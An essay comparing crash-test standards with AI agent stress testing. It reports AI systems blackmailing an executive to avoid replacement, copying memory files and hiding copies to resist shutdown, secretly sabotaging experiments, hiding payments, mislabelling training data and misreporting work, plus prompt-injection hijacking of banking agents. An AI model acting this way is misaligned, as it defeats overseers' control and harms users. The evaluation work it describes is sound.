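# What car crash-test history teaches about standardising stress tests for AI agents

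## What a crash test and an agent stress test measure

In a crash test, engineers run a production car into a barrier at a set speed, with instrumented dummies belted into the seats, and use the readings to estimate how badly the same crash would hurt a person. Every car hits the same barrier in the same way, so buyers can compare the results. Governments base minimum standards on such tests, and several organisations publish the results as ratings.

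An agent stress test applies the same idea to software. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser, code or a payment system, usually over many steps. Testers give the agent a job in a simulated workplace, add a source of pressure or attack, and look at what the agent has done by the end. A scenario is one fixed situation of this kind, or the impact set-up in a car test. A suite is a set of scenarios that testers run and score under one written protocol, and the specimen is the particular car or model version they test.

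### A frontal crash, from barrier to score

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that insurers set up in 1959, has been crashing cars off-centre since 1995. IIHS's *Moderate overlap front* describes the current test, in which a car travels at 40 mph (64 km/h) into a stationary barrier and 40% of its front width, called the overlap, strikes it. The barrier's face deforms roughly as another car would, because the test represents a collision between two cars travelling in opposite directions at a little under 40 mph each. Because less than half of the front takes the load, the structure on one side must absorb most of the energy and may push back into the cabin. The crash lasts between a tenth and a fifth of a second, based on figures in IEEE's *Vehicle crash testing*.

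The car carries two dummies. The one in the driver's seat represents an average man, or 50th-percentile male, who is 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighs 171 pounds according to *Crash test dummies*, a page from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. The one behind it represents a 5th-percentile female, the size of a very small woman or a 12-year-old child. The earlier version of the test, described in IIHS's *Original moderate overlap front*, used only a driver dummy. IIHS began to replace that version in 2022.

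Sensors in the driver dummy's head, neck, chest, legs and feet record the loads on each. The rear dummy also has a pressure mat over its chest and a gauge on the shoulder belt. High-speed film and greasepaint show where the dummies moved, and technicians measure how far the car's structure was pushed into the cabin.

IIHS uses a table of cut-offs to turn these readings into ratings. Its *Moderate Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation 2.0 Rating Guidelines* (2024) list 32 measures for the driver alone, in four body regions: head and neck, chest, thigh and hip, and legs and feet. Engineers use these measures to work out injury criteria, which are dummy measurements tied to a probability of injury. For example, chest compression is rated good if the crash pushes the breastbone in by 50 mm or less, acceptable up to 60 mm, marginal up to 75 mm, and poor beyond that. A region takes the rating of its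 worst criterion, so low spine acceleration can't make up for severe chest compression.

A test with one average-sized dummy in one seating position is weak evidence about a taller driver, or one who sits closer to the wheel. IIHS therefore also reviews the crash film and gives demerits for things that could have hurt someone else. A car gets three demerits if most of the dummy's head passes through the plane of the side window, and ten if a door comes open. Ten demerits are enough for a poor rating on that part of the score. A separate structure rating measures how well the cabin kept its shape.

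These measurements show fairly exactly what one collision did to two dummies. Any broader conclusion is an inference, and IIHS says that ratings can be compared only between vehicles of similar weight, because the severity of a frontal crash depends on the vehicle's weight. A small hatchback and a large SUV can both be rated good, but the hatchback's driver would still be at greater risk if the two collided head-on.

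### A hijacking attempt, in the same order

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for testing agents against instructions that an attacker has planted in an email, a file or a web page the agent will open during a task. These attacks can work because a language model takes in instructions and data as a single run of text and has no formal way to tell them apart. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, calls this agent hijacking in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, and its staff used AgentDojo for their own experiments.

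In one scenario from AgentDojo's banking environment, the user asks an agent to pay a bill. The test specimen is a model connected to eleven banking tools, plus any defence its developer has added. The equivalent of the barrier is a hostile instruction planted in data the agent has to read to do the task, and the attacker's goal is a transfer to the attacker's own account. Just as a crash tester fixes speed and overlap before a test, the agent's tester fixes the user task, the attacker's goal, the attack method and where the instruction is planted. Changing any of these makes it a different test.

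The simulated bank serves as the crash-test dummy. Its balances, bills and payees are invented, so damaging them harms no one. In place of sensors, AgentDojo uses short programs that inspect the state of the environment after the agent finishes. One returns yes or no on whether the agent completed the user's task, and another on whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a second language model as the judge, because an instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

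That is one scenario in a suite that covers four environments. Within each environment, the suite pairs every user task with every attacker's goal. An office workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 pairs. A Slack messaging environment has 21 tasks and 5 goals (105 pairs), a travel agency has 20 and 7 (140), and a bank has 16 and 9 (144). In total, 97 user tasks produce 629 security cases. Some of those tasks take as many as 18 tool calls.

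Debenedetti and colleagues report the outcome as three fractions. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without hostile side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

A safety test for agents also needs to measure utility, because an agent that declined every job would pass all 629 security cases while being useless. Crash tests don't have this problem, since a car can't earn a good rating by failing to drive. In the 2024 results, weaker models were often harder to exploit, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this was because they tended to fail at the attacker's task even after they started following the planted instruction.

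The comparison is inexact in other ways too. An injury criterion is measured on a scale, but AgentDojo's security check is a yes or a no, so an agent tricked into sending a harmless email and one tricked into giving away a login code each count as one failure. The same agent can also behave differently on two identical runs, which is why CAISI repeated some attacks 25 times. Attackers also study the agents they target, unlike the concrete block in a crash test. Debenedetti and colleagues thought it extremely easy to build a defence against any one known attack, so they designed AgentDojo to let others keep adding new attacks.

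CAISI repaired faults in the framework's stock scenarios and wrote new goals for the attacker, including running a downloaded program on the user's computer and sending phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The framework was still in use in August 2026, when *StepGuard* (2026) used it to test a guard model that screens each tool call before the agent makes it.

### The legal floor and the ratings above it

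Crash tests serve two purposes that people easily confuse. A legal standard sets the minimum a car must meet to go on sale, and a narrow pass counts the same as a wide one. A rating programme tests beyond that minimum and publishes scores, so manufacturers benefit from doing better than the law requires.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the floor. *Our Family Works to Protect Your Family* (NHTSA, 2015) recounts that Congress created the power to issue federal vehicle standards in 1966 and that NHTSA dates from 1970. One of the original standards, No. 204, shows how simple a floor can be. Its text, which FR Tracker reproduces in a May 2025 proposal, allows a 30 mph barrier crash to push the steering column back no more than five inches (127 mm). It took effect on 1 January 1968 and involves no dummy. Requirements based on dummy readings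 arrived in 1973, with No. 208. In June 2026 NHTSA (2026) dropped No. 204 for any vehicle that its maker certifies to the frontal crash requirements of No. 208.

NHTSA also runs a rating programme, the New Car Assessment Program, which awards up to five stars. Its frontal test differs from the IIHS test. According to Work Truck, the car hits a rigid barrier across its full width at 35 mph. IIHS has no power to keep a car off the market and depends on publicity. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, started in 1997 and also tests beyond what regulators require.

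The head injury criterion shows the gap between meeting the legal minimum and earning a good safety rating. It summarises the acceleration of a crash-test dummy's head over 15 milliseconds in a single number. The US airbag rule allows a value of up to 700. On the IIHS scale, 700 is the border between acceptable and marginal, and a good rating requires 560 or less. The rule and the IIHS rating use different crash tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a reading that just satisfies the law falls near the middle of the rating scale.

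Crash tests need a standard body in the seat. Researchers at Wayne State University in Detroit began with cadavers, but no two were alike, so results were hard to compare from one crash to the next, according to APS News' *Birth of Samuel W. Alderson, inventor of the crash test dummy* (2011). Manufactured dummies removed that problem. The first was made for aircraft ejection seats. The first ones built for cars, the V.I.P. series, date from 1968 according to APS News, or 1966 according to the dummy maker Humanetics. IIHS still uses the Hybrid III, which came out in 1977, in the driver's seat.

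Later tests in the history mostly introduced new crash set-ups. IIHS began with the moderate overlap test because research had found off-centre crashes at least as common as full-frontal ones, according to Jalopnik's *Here's How IIHS Crash Tests Have Evolved Over Almost 30 Years*. It then added a test with a narrower overlap, which IIHS's *Small overlap front* describes as a 40 mph crash into a rigid barrier that catches only 25% of the car's front. Many cars failed this test when IIHS introduced it in 2012, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), and five years later IIHS added the same test for the passenger's side.

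| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1949 | Sierra Sam, the first purpose-built dummy, tests aircraft ejection seats |
| 1966 or 1968 | The V.I.P. series, the first dummies built for cars |
| 1968 | The original US federal safety standards take effect |
| 1979 | The US government starts its rating programme for new cars |
| 1995 | IIHS introduces the moderate overlap test |
| 1997 | Euro NCAP begins |
| 2012 | IIHS adds the small overlap test on the driver's side |
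| 2017 | IIHS adds the small overlap test on the passenger's side |
| 2026 | Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols take effect |

### Crash tests for AI, proposed and attempted

*The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) argued that AI needed its own IIHS. It said that AI companies knew far more about their models than any regulator did, and that an independent body that kept devising new measurements could narrow the gap. Frazier mainly wanted to copy the institution, with its test facilities, its experts, and the public trust that lets it contradict manufacturers, and paid less attention to the tests themselves. The one benchmark Frazier held up as a model measures how well AI systems acquire new skills, which is more like testing a car's speed than crash-testing it.

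Frazier acknowledged that the parallel with car crashes has limits. Crashes are immediate and visible, and the public knows their causes and effects, whereas some harms from AI may build up over years, with a severity that nobody can state in advance. This is a strong objection to a test for the slow entrenchment of a political regime, for example, but a much weaker one to a test for hijacked payments, because that harm is over in seconds and leaves a record in the account.

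In May 2026, the US nonprofit Common Sense Media turned the comparison into a programme by opening its Youth AI Safety Institute. The launch statement by Common Sense Media (2026) called the approach "modeled on independent crash-test ratings", and Bruce Reed, the nonprofit's head of AI, promised in *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (2026) to test chatbots as rigorously as cars. The institute examines how chatbots and similar products treat children, so it is not a rating programme for agents, but it is an attempt to do for AI products what IIHS does for cars. The press immediately raised the difficulties.

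Hajdari, in *Margrethe Vestager backs new AI Safety Institute for children*, noted that the institute had yet to explain what a crash test for a chatbot would look like, and that some of its money came from companies whose products it would rate. Duffy, in *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*, expected AI tools to be much harder to judge than cars, partly because AI models can gain new abilities, and with them new risks, every week or month. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, raised a similar worry in an interview with Reed, that it is hard to standardise tests for products that behave differently in different contexts. Reed conceded that the technical challenge was big but thought it would be harder to get agreement on what is acceptable for children.

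The Youth AI Safety Institute has since published its method in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. Researchers pose as teenagers of various kinds and write a custom test plan for each product. They hold the product to minimum thresholds on the most serious harms (it must catch 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis, for instance) and rate its risk on a five-level scale from minimal to unacceptable. A severe harm that occurs often enough decides the overall rating, which resembles the worst-reading rule at IIHS. But IIHS runs every car into the same barrier, and custom test plans give up some of the comparability that made crash ratings useful to buyers. The institute seems aware of this, since its homepage says it means to turn the work into "repeatable, automated tests" over time.

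In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for teenagers. The testers used more than 4,000 prompts and ran the same set of tests before and after OpenAI launched its new mode for teenagers. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers to outside help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. OpenAI rejected the findings and challenged parts of the method. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company said that much of the testing of parental alerts took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take hours. It also said that the ability to leave a study mode during hours set by a parent, which the testers had marked down as a loophole, was intentional.

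The second complaint supports Reed's point, because the two sides disagreed about what the control was for, and prompting could not settle that. The first complaint is about how the testers prepared the specimen. IIHS and manufacturers can argue about such things before the crash, over a written protocol that applies to every car.

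## Choosing which scenarios to standardise

A crash-test programme can afford to stage only a few impacts, so its engineers must choose ones that represent the rest. They have based these choices mostly on injury records, but have also had to weigh each test's realism, severity, repeatability and cost.

### From accident reports to a flat wall

In 1951, Cornell University and the insurance company Liberty Mutual began a joint study of what injures people in car accidents. The Henry Ford museum's account of the project, *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car*, describes how the team gathered police reports and medical records from around the country. Car doors often burst open in a crash, and anyone thrown out was more than twice as likely to suffer a serious injury. People in the back seat were three times safer than people in the front. To make these comparisons, the team needed records of people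 who stayed in the car as well as those thrown out, and of people in the back seat as well as the front.

Research like this showed which parts of a car hurt people, but it didn't settle how fast a test car should crash or what it should hit. The US government chose a flat, rigid wall. Under federal standard No. 208, the car hits the wall at up to 30 mph (48 km/h), either square-on or at an angle of up to 30 degrees. The government's rating programme runs the test square-on at 35 mph (56 km/h). Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a 35 mph crash involves 36% more energy than one at 30 mph. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) says the government's programme began in 1978, while other accounts say 1979.

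When a car hits a wall across its full width, the whole front structure shares the load. The cabin mostly keeps its shape, but the car stops abruptly, and the belts and airbags must restrain the dummies. In *Review of Potential Test Procedures for FMVSS No. 208* (1998), a study for NHTSA, Hollowell, Gabler and colleagues expected this test to produce a sharp deceleration and no more than 15 cm of intrusion, the distance that parts of the car push into the cabin. It is therefore mainly a test of belts and airbags. In its early years it also exposed structural faults, because steering columns in light trucks often moved far back towards the driver.

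Hollowell and colleagues gave largely practical reasons for keeping the concrete wall. Hitting it reproduces a head-on crash between two identical cars travelling at the same speed, and every car goes through about the same change of speed, whatever its weight. NHTSA had also crashed cars into each other for research, but it ruled this out for a legal test because any production car it chose as the striking vehicle would eventually become unavailable and would come with too many combinations of engine, transmission and air conditioning.

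Results vary even when cars are crashed into a wall. *Repeatability of Frontal Offset Crash Tests* (Meyerson, Zuby and Lund) describes a NHTSA trial in which three test sites crashed 12 identically equipped Chevrolet Citations at 35 mph. The cars were all built in a single shift, and the testers welded the seats in position. The driver dummy's head injury criterion still ranged from 522 to 954. The cars had no airbags, so a slight difference in how far the steering column moved changed which part of the wheel rim the head struck, and in two tests the head missed the wheel altogether. One site consistently got higher readings than the others, and nobody could explain why.

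The wall test also failed to represent many real crashes. Hollowell and colleagues compared each candidate test with records from the National Automotive Sampling System (NASS), a federal programme that investigated a sample of crashes in detail and weighted each one to represent many others. Their sample covered about 2,700 drivers with airbags in frontal crashes between 1988 and 1996, and its 64 deaths represented 3,488 nationally. Wall tests at 0 to 30 degrees matched the crashes of about 45% of the drivers who died or were seriously injured. A test with a moving, deformable barrier would have matched about 70%, but it needed another two or three years of development, and Hollowell and colleagues recommended keeping the wall.

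### Moving the barrier to one side

Mercedes-Benz engineers had decided much earlier that a flat wall was the wrong model for most frontal crashes. According to *Frontal Offset Crash Testing for Approx. 15 Years* (1990), most real frontal collisions involve only part of the car's front, and crashing a car into a wall, whether square-on or at an angle, does not reproduce the damage, even at 35 mph. The company therefore set up a test with 40% overlap. *The Significance of Frontal Offset Collisions in Real World Accidents* (1990) derives the same overlap from accident investigations, with test speeds of up to 55 km/h (34 mph).

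*Offset frontal impacts* (O'Neill, Lund and colleagues, 1994) found that off-centre crashes were at least as common as full-width ones in the United States. The IIHS researchers used NASS data from 1990 to 1992 and counted a crash as off-centre if the direct damage covered two-thirds or less of the front. Intrusion played a large part in the injuries, especially to the legs. The researchers concluded that a car needed at least two frontal tests, a full-width one for the belts and airbags and an offset one for the structure. IIHS began offset testing the following year, at 40% overlap, which is a single point in the wide range the study counted as off-centre.

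European researchers expected the barrier's deformable face to make results more repeatable as well as more realistic, because a small sideways error in the car's position matters less when the barrier's edge is soft. Meyerson and colleagues checked the repeatability on seven models that IIHS had crashed twice. For two small cars and two passenger vans, intrusion measurements from the two tests differed by at most 2 to 3 cm. The Infiniti Q45 was less consistent. A rail on its left side buckled in the first test, but stayed straight in the second and pushed further into the footwell.

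IIHS also had to choose a speed. Aylor, Nolan and colleagues, in *How the 64.4km/h (40mi/h) Frontal Offset Deformable Barrier Crash Test...*, later compared the 40 mph test with offset crashes on the road. Almost 80% of the serious injuries, and just over 60% of the deaths, happened in crashes where the car's change of speed during the impact was at or below the test's average. Investigators estimate that change from the crushed metal. For 232 vehicles that had all hit the same barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h), the estimates ranged from 27 to 74 km/h, so the 80% is only a rough figure. Apart from realism, Aylor and colleagues noted that a consumer test has to produce a range of results, or buyers can't use it to choose between cars.

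Some critics wanted harder tests. The consumer group Public Citizen pointed out that only 15% of the vehicles in fatal head-on crashes in 2003 were travelling at 35 mph or less, while half were travelling at 50 mph or more. These figures don't contradict the IIHS's, because travelling speed differs from the change of speed in the impact, but they do show that many deaths happened in crashes more severe than the government's test.

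A harder test can have side effects, though. Designers make a car stiffer to limit intrusion, but make its front end less stiff to soften the deceleration. Hollowell and colleagues reported that some safety researchers worried an offset test would encourage stiff fronts that do more damage to other cars. NHTSA later estimated that adding such a test to the legal standard could prevent 1,300 to 8,000 leg injuries a year, and it crashed vehicles into each other to check for this harm.

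### The crashes that well-rated cars still failed

By the mid-2000s most new cars did well in both tests, but people were still dying in those cars. *Full Frontal Crashes* (Zuby, 2009) describes how IIHS researchers reviewed NASS case files from 2000 to 2006 for 116 belted drivers and front passengers who had died or been seriously injured in cars with good offset ratings. The researchers sorted the cases by pattern of damage.

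| Type of crash | Share of cases | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Small overlap | 24% | The most common type among crashes where intrusion contributed to injury |
| Moderate overlap | 24% | About half had little intrusion; the rest were much faster than the IIHS test |
| Centre impact with a tree, pole or post | 19% | Almost no severe intrusion |
| Underride, where the car goes beneath a larger vehicle | 14 cases | Half were fatal; eight involved medium or heavy trucks |
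| Full width | 6% | No deaths, and little or no intrusion |

IIHS could not have chosen the small overlap on frequency alone, because moderate overlaps were just as common. But it already had a moderate overlap test, and the moderate overlap crashes in which cabins had collapsed were far more severe than that test. IIHS had also tried crashing cars into poles, but the dummies' readings didn't match the chest and abdominal injuries of real people. Part of the remedy for underrides was a better guard on the truck. The researchers also set aside crashes too extreme for any test to address, such as one in which a car went off an open drawbridge. In small overlaps, they could see a specific weakness in the car that a designer could fix.

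The low figure for full-width crashes isn't a reason to drop the full-width test, because when a test works, the injuries that justified it become rare in the records. Zuby thought the figure would have been higher 20 or 30 years earlier, and credited the government's test with the change.

IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated cars. The underlying sample was 116 people, including passengers, and only about 28 of them were in small overlap crashes. Other evidence pointed the same way. NHTSA reviewed 122 deaths of belted front occupants in newer cars and found that, apart from exceedingly severe crashes, the main cause was that the car's structure had not properly engaged with whatever it hit. A Swedish study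 had classed 34% of fatal frontal crashes as small overlaps.

The weakness arises because the two long rails behind the bumper, which absorb most of the energy in a frontal crash, sit well in from the sides. This leaves about 20% of the car's width on each side without such a structure. Claims Journal (2012) reported at the test's launch that an impact there sends the force straight into the front wheel, suspension and firewall, and can push the wheel back into the footwell.

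IIHS still had to turn this into one repeatable crash. *Development of a Frontal Small Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation Test* (2013) describes 16 crashes at 40 mph, with three midsize models in up to six set-ups. In two set-ups the car hit another car, either head-on or at a 15-degree angle. In the other four it hit a stationary barrier:

- A soft barrier with 20% overlap was too mild. It caused little intrusion and little of the sideways movement seen in crashes between cars.
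- A flat, rigid barrier with a tight corner and 20% overlap generally caused the most intrusion, but again too little sideways movement.
- A rigid pole with 25% overlap moved the car sideways realistically, but wasn't severe enough to test the cabin.
- A flat, rigid barrier with a rounder corner and 25% overlap did both, and its corner was about as round as many roadside trees and poles.

IIHS chose the last of these. The angled crash between two cars produced the highest injury readings, but it was awkward to run. IIHS couldn't turn its runways, so engineers had to bolt guide rails to the floor to steer the cars, and the swerve disturbed the dummies before impact.

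The engineers also asked whether one set-up could represent the others. The Volvo S60 had the best overall result in every set-up they tried it in, which suggested that a design that did well in one small-overlap crash would do well in the rest. This is encouraging, but they tested only three models and did not test the Volvo in two of the set-ups, including the harsh angled one. The test also separated cars well at first, with about 10% of the first vehicles rated good and 40% rated poor. Manufacturers then redesigned their cars, and nearly all earned a good rating.

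### Scenarios that researchers invent

AI agents have no equivalent of the NASS files, and researchers invented the best-known scenarios for testing their conduct. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. In the main scenario the model plays Alex, an agent that reads all of a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Alex learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is about to replace it with another model and is having an affair. The researchers wanted to see whether Alex would blackmail him.

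The researchers varied two sources of pressure, the threat of replacement and a conflict between Alex's assigned goal and the company's new direction. Some runs had both, some had one, and a control had neither. The researchers also removed the harmless alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors shared his views. Because only one option remained, any misbehaviour would take the same form, which made it possible to compare models. With both pressures present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

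Crash testers make similar decisions. Removing the model's other options makes the scenario more severe, much as raising the speed does in a crash test. Anthropic first ran the scenario on a real desktop, where the model read screenshots and moved a mouse, but found this too cumbersome for hundreds of runs and switched to text, giving up some realism.

Anthropic had no way to relate the severity of its scenarios to real use. It thought the exact scenarios were unlikely to occur, and at the time it knew of no such behaviour in a real deployment. Aylor and colleagues, by contrast, could say roughly where a 40 mph offset crash falls among real crashes. Nobody can yet say whether Alex's situation is more like that crash or the car on the drawbridge. The 96% is the share of cornered agents that turn to blackmail, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents will be cornered.

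By the following summer, Anthropic had reported substantial progress against the blackmail scenarios, and Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They imagined jobs in which an agent's failure would do real damage, wrote them up as simulations, and ran them with Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the people and systems around the agent under test. They then read the transcripts and kept the most revealing ones. In one, an agent secretly disables an experiment it objects to. In another, it helps a company founder hide a $35,000 payment from investors. Other agents mislabel training data to protect behaviour they approve of, or coach a nervous employee to leak a safety result.

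To see how often the failures recurred, Lynch and colleagues ran most of the finished scenarios 20 times on each model. In the experiment scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro made secret changes in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 in one, and the other ten models in none. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these results, because they had refined the scenario against a few of them, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. IIHS would create the same problem if it crashed one car repeatedly to find the angle at which its cabin folded, then tested every other car at that angle. Twenty runs is also few enough that, by the researchers' method for calculating error margins, a model that never failed could still have a true failure rate of about 16%.

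Small changes to a scenario can also change the results a lot. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed Kyle under the standard prompt, but did so in 12% of runs after Anthropic made a small addition to it. In the leak scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 disclosed secrets more often in early versions, where the human colleague took a more active part. IIHS had a similar concern, so it tried its cars in several set-ups before choosing one. Agent testers can do this far more cheaply. They could write half a dozen versions of a scenario, run several models through all of them, and standardise a version only if the models rank in roughly the same order each time.

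### What incident reports and logs could add

One of the 2026 scenarios did start from a real event. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer into changing their mind. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which gives a model broad permissions to act for its user. Lynch and colleagues simulated a similar agent, but in their scenario the operator wanted to shut it down. A Gemini model that had been told to accept a shutdown gracefully copied its memory files to a public site. When the operator told it to remove them, it made a secret copy elsewhere. This result is worrying, but it concerns a different failure from the matplotlib case. A scenario modelled on the IIHS approach would have kept the rejected code change and measured how often agents retaliate.

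Two collections of incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, draw heavily on news coverage. News outlets are more likely to report an agent attacking a named programmer than one overwriting a spreadsheet. They also leave out exposure, meaning how many agents did the same kind of job, with the same permissions, without any trouble, and the public record as a whole mostly lacks these counts.

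Deployment logs could supply them, because logs cover uneventful jobs as well as failures. The companies that build and use agents hold these logs, which are full of private information. Someone also has to inspect the logs. In the experiment scenario, Gemini's sabotage left a completed run and a positive status report, and a search for error messages would have found nothing. The NASS method suits this problem because inspectors could draw a random sample of jobs, examine each one closely whether or not anybody had complained, and weight the results to represent all jobs.

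### Ranking five failures of an office agent

Suppose an agent handles email, files and payments, and a test suite has room for three scenarios. The testers estimate how often each failure happens per 100,000 jobs and multiply that by the failure's average cost. They do this once with frequencies from 100,000 inspected jobs, and once with frequencies guessed by people who know about agent failures mainly from the news. All the figures are invented.

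| Failure | Average cost | Recorded frequency | Loss, from records | Guessed frequency | Loss, from guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a confidential file to the wrong person | $2,000 | 40 | $80,000 | 20 | $40,000 |
| Reports an unfinished job as done | $100 | 500 | $50,000 | 50 | $5,000 |
| Overwrites a shared record | $500 | 60 | $30,000 | 12 | $6,000 |
| Pays a forged invoice | $10,000 | 2 | $20,000 | 10 | $100,000 |
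| Blackmails a manager | $500,000 | 0 | $0 | 1 | $500,000 |

Based on the records, we would choose the first three failures. Using the guesses instead would change two of the three choices, giving us blackmail, the forged invoice and the misdirected file, even though the costs are the same in both columns.

Finding no blackmail in 100,000 jobs doesn't show that it never happens. If something hasn't happened in a given number of independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number, at 95% confidence. For blackmail, that is three cases per 100,000 jobs and a loss of up to $1.5 million, far more than the other four failures combined. To show that blackmail costs less than overwritten records, the testers would need to inspect about five million jobs and find no cases. Records are therefore useful for ranking common failures, but they are poor at ruling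 out rare, expensive ones. A sensible suite would take most of its scenarios from records and reserve one for a severe failure that nobody has recorded yet, and its publisher would tell readers which scenario that was.

The record for the forged invoice may mislead too, because attackers adapt. Two cases in 100,000 jobs may only mean that few criminals have tried it. If the suite leaves the failure out and developers neglect it, criminals have a reason to try it more often.

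Agent records also go out of date faster than crash records. IIHS could use crashes from 2000 to 2006 to design a test for 2012 because cars changed so slowly that the old weakness remained. In the experiment scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 openly interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and its successor, Opus 4.7, did so in two. Testers who rank failures from one version's logs would have to recheck the ranking with each new version.

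## Turning a test run into a score

After a crash test, engineers have sensor readings, film and a wrecked car, and must turn them into something a buyer can use. Euro NCAP converts each reading into points, and the points into stars. Both conversions depend on decisions about how much risk is acceptable and which failures matter most. People who test AI agents face the same decisions, usually with cruder measurements.

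### From millimetres to points

Euro NCAP's chest score starts from a risk curve, a graph of the probability of injury at each dummy reading. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, by Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, explains the limits that Euro NCAP first set for the average-male Hybrid III dummy. A car earned full marks for the chest at a compression of 22 mm, which stood for a 5% risk of serious injury, and no marks at 50 mm, which stood for a 50% risk. "Serious" means level 3 or above on the six-level Abbreviated Injury Scale.

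The 50 mm limit came from work on European legislation and was a basic minimum. Euro NCAP added the 22 mm limit because the legal one was too lenient to identify the best designs. In 2015 it lowered the zero-points limit from 50 mm to 42 mm, which corresponds to a 25% risk. A car with a reading of 45 mm would have lost the few points it earned under the old limit, although its occupants were no worse off. IIHS, which uses the same model of dummy in a different crash, still rates anything up to 50 mm as good. The risk curve doesn't show which programme is right, because the cut-off depends on how much risk the programme will accept.

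Euro NCAP's current rules, the *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026), divide the range between the two limits into three equal colour bands, with green below the range and red above it. The offset test now uses a newer driver dummy called THOR, whose chest limits are 35 mm and 60 mm. The driver's chest and abdomen are worth up to 1.25 points.

| Chest compression | Colour | Share of points | Points |
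|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 mm | Green | 100% | 1.25 |
| 35 to 43.3 mm | Yellow | 80% | 1.00 |
| 43.3 to 51.7 mm | Orange | 40% | 0.50 |
| 51.7 to 60 mm | Brown | 20% | 0.25 |
| 60 mm or more | Red | 0% | 0 |

A car with a reading of 44 mm gets half as many points as one with 43 mm, even though a millimetre makes little difference to a person. Euro NCAP reduces this problem by accepting a manufacturer's prediction if the test result is close enough to it.

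The chest and abdomen have other criteria too, and the worst result sets the score, as at IIHS. Engineers then subtract penalties for things the dummy's sensors may miss. For example, if the shoulder belt pulls with 6 kilonewtons or more, they subtract 40% of the region's maximum score, which reduces a driver's chest in the orange band to zero.

These points look more exact than the science behind them. THOR had no reliable risk curve when Euro NCAP chose the limits, so the working group based them largely on how stiff THOR's ribcage is compared with the Hybrid III's. Ellway and colleagues also report that the group rejected more lifelike chest measures because readings from individual ribs still varied too much.

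WorldSID, the side-impact dummy, can give badly misleading readings. If its arm lines up with the top rib, the arm can press on the rib during the crash. A small change in the arm's starting position can raise the rib reading from about 20 mm to 40 mm, which raises the estimated risk of chest injury from 0% to 50%. The problem affects very few tests, and specialists haven't agreed on its cause. Euro NCAP may now assess that rib differently, but only if the manufacturer warned of the problem before the test and can show with simulations that the arm caused it.

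### The weakest stage sets the stars

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has scored cars in four stages, each worth 100 points. Safe Driving includes seatbelt reminders and driver monitoring, and Crash Avoidance covers automatic braking and steering. Crash Protection includes the crash tests, and Post-Crash Safety covers rescue. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) requires at least 80 points in every stage for five stars, 70 for four, 60 for three, 50 for two and 40 for one. But the thresholds for Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance start lower, at 60 and 70 points for five stars in 2026, to give manufacturers time to adapt.

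Suppose a car scores 90 for Safe Driving, 95 for Crash Avoidance, 62 for Crash Protection and 93 for Post-Crash Safety. Its average is 85, but it gets three stars because of the 62. Euro NCAP allows up to five surplus points to be moved between neighbouring stages among the first three, but that would raise the 62 only to 67. It also rounds stage scores down, so a car with 79.879 points in a stage gets 79 and misses five stars. It uses a weighted average of the stages only to choose the best cars of the year.

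Basing the overall rating on the weakest stage stops good brakes from making up for a weak cabin, but within a stage, good results can still make up for bad ones. The driver's chest in the offset test is worth 1.25 of the 100 points for Crash Protection, so a car that crushed the driver's chest and did everything else perfectly would still score 98.

Euro NCAP therefore adds what it calls backstops. If a critical body region scores zero in a physical test, the car can't get five stars, whatever its total. In frontal crashes, the critical regions for the driver and adult passengers are the head and neck, and the chest and abdomen. A zero for the legs doesn't trigger a backstop. The penalty is fairly mild, because the car can still get four stars.

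### A broken seat and four stars

In September 2025 Euro NCAP published a rating for the MG 3, a small hatchback, but advised buyers not to rely on it. The latch that holds the driver's seat on its rails had failed during the frontal offset test. The seat twisted partway through the crash and put extra load on the dummy's right leg, where Euro NCAP rated protection as poor. The Australian motoring organisation NRMA reported that one side of the seat slid forward by 111.5 mm.

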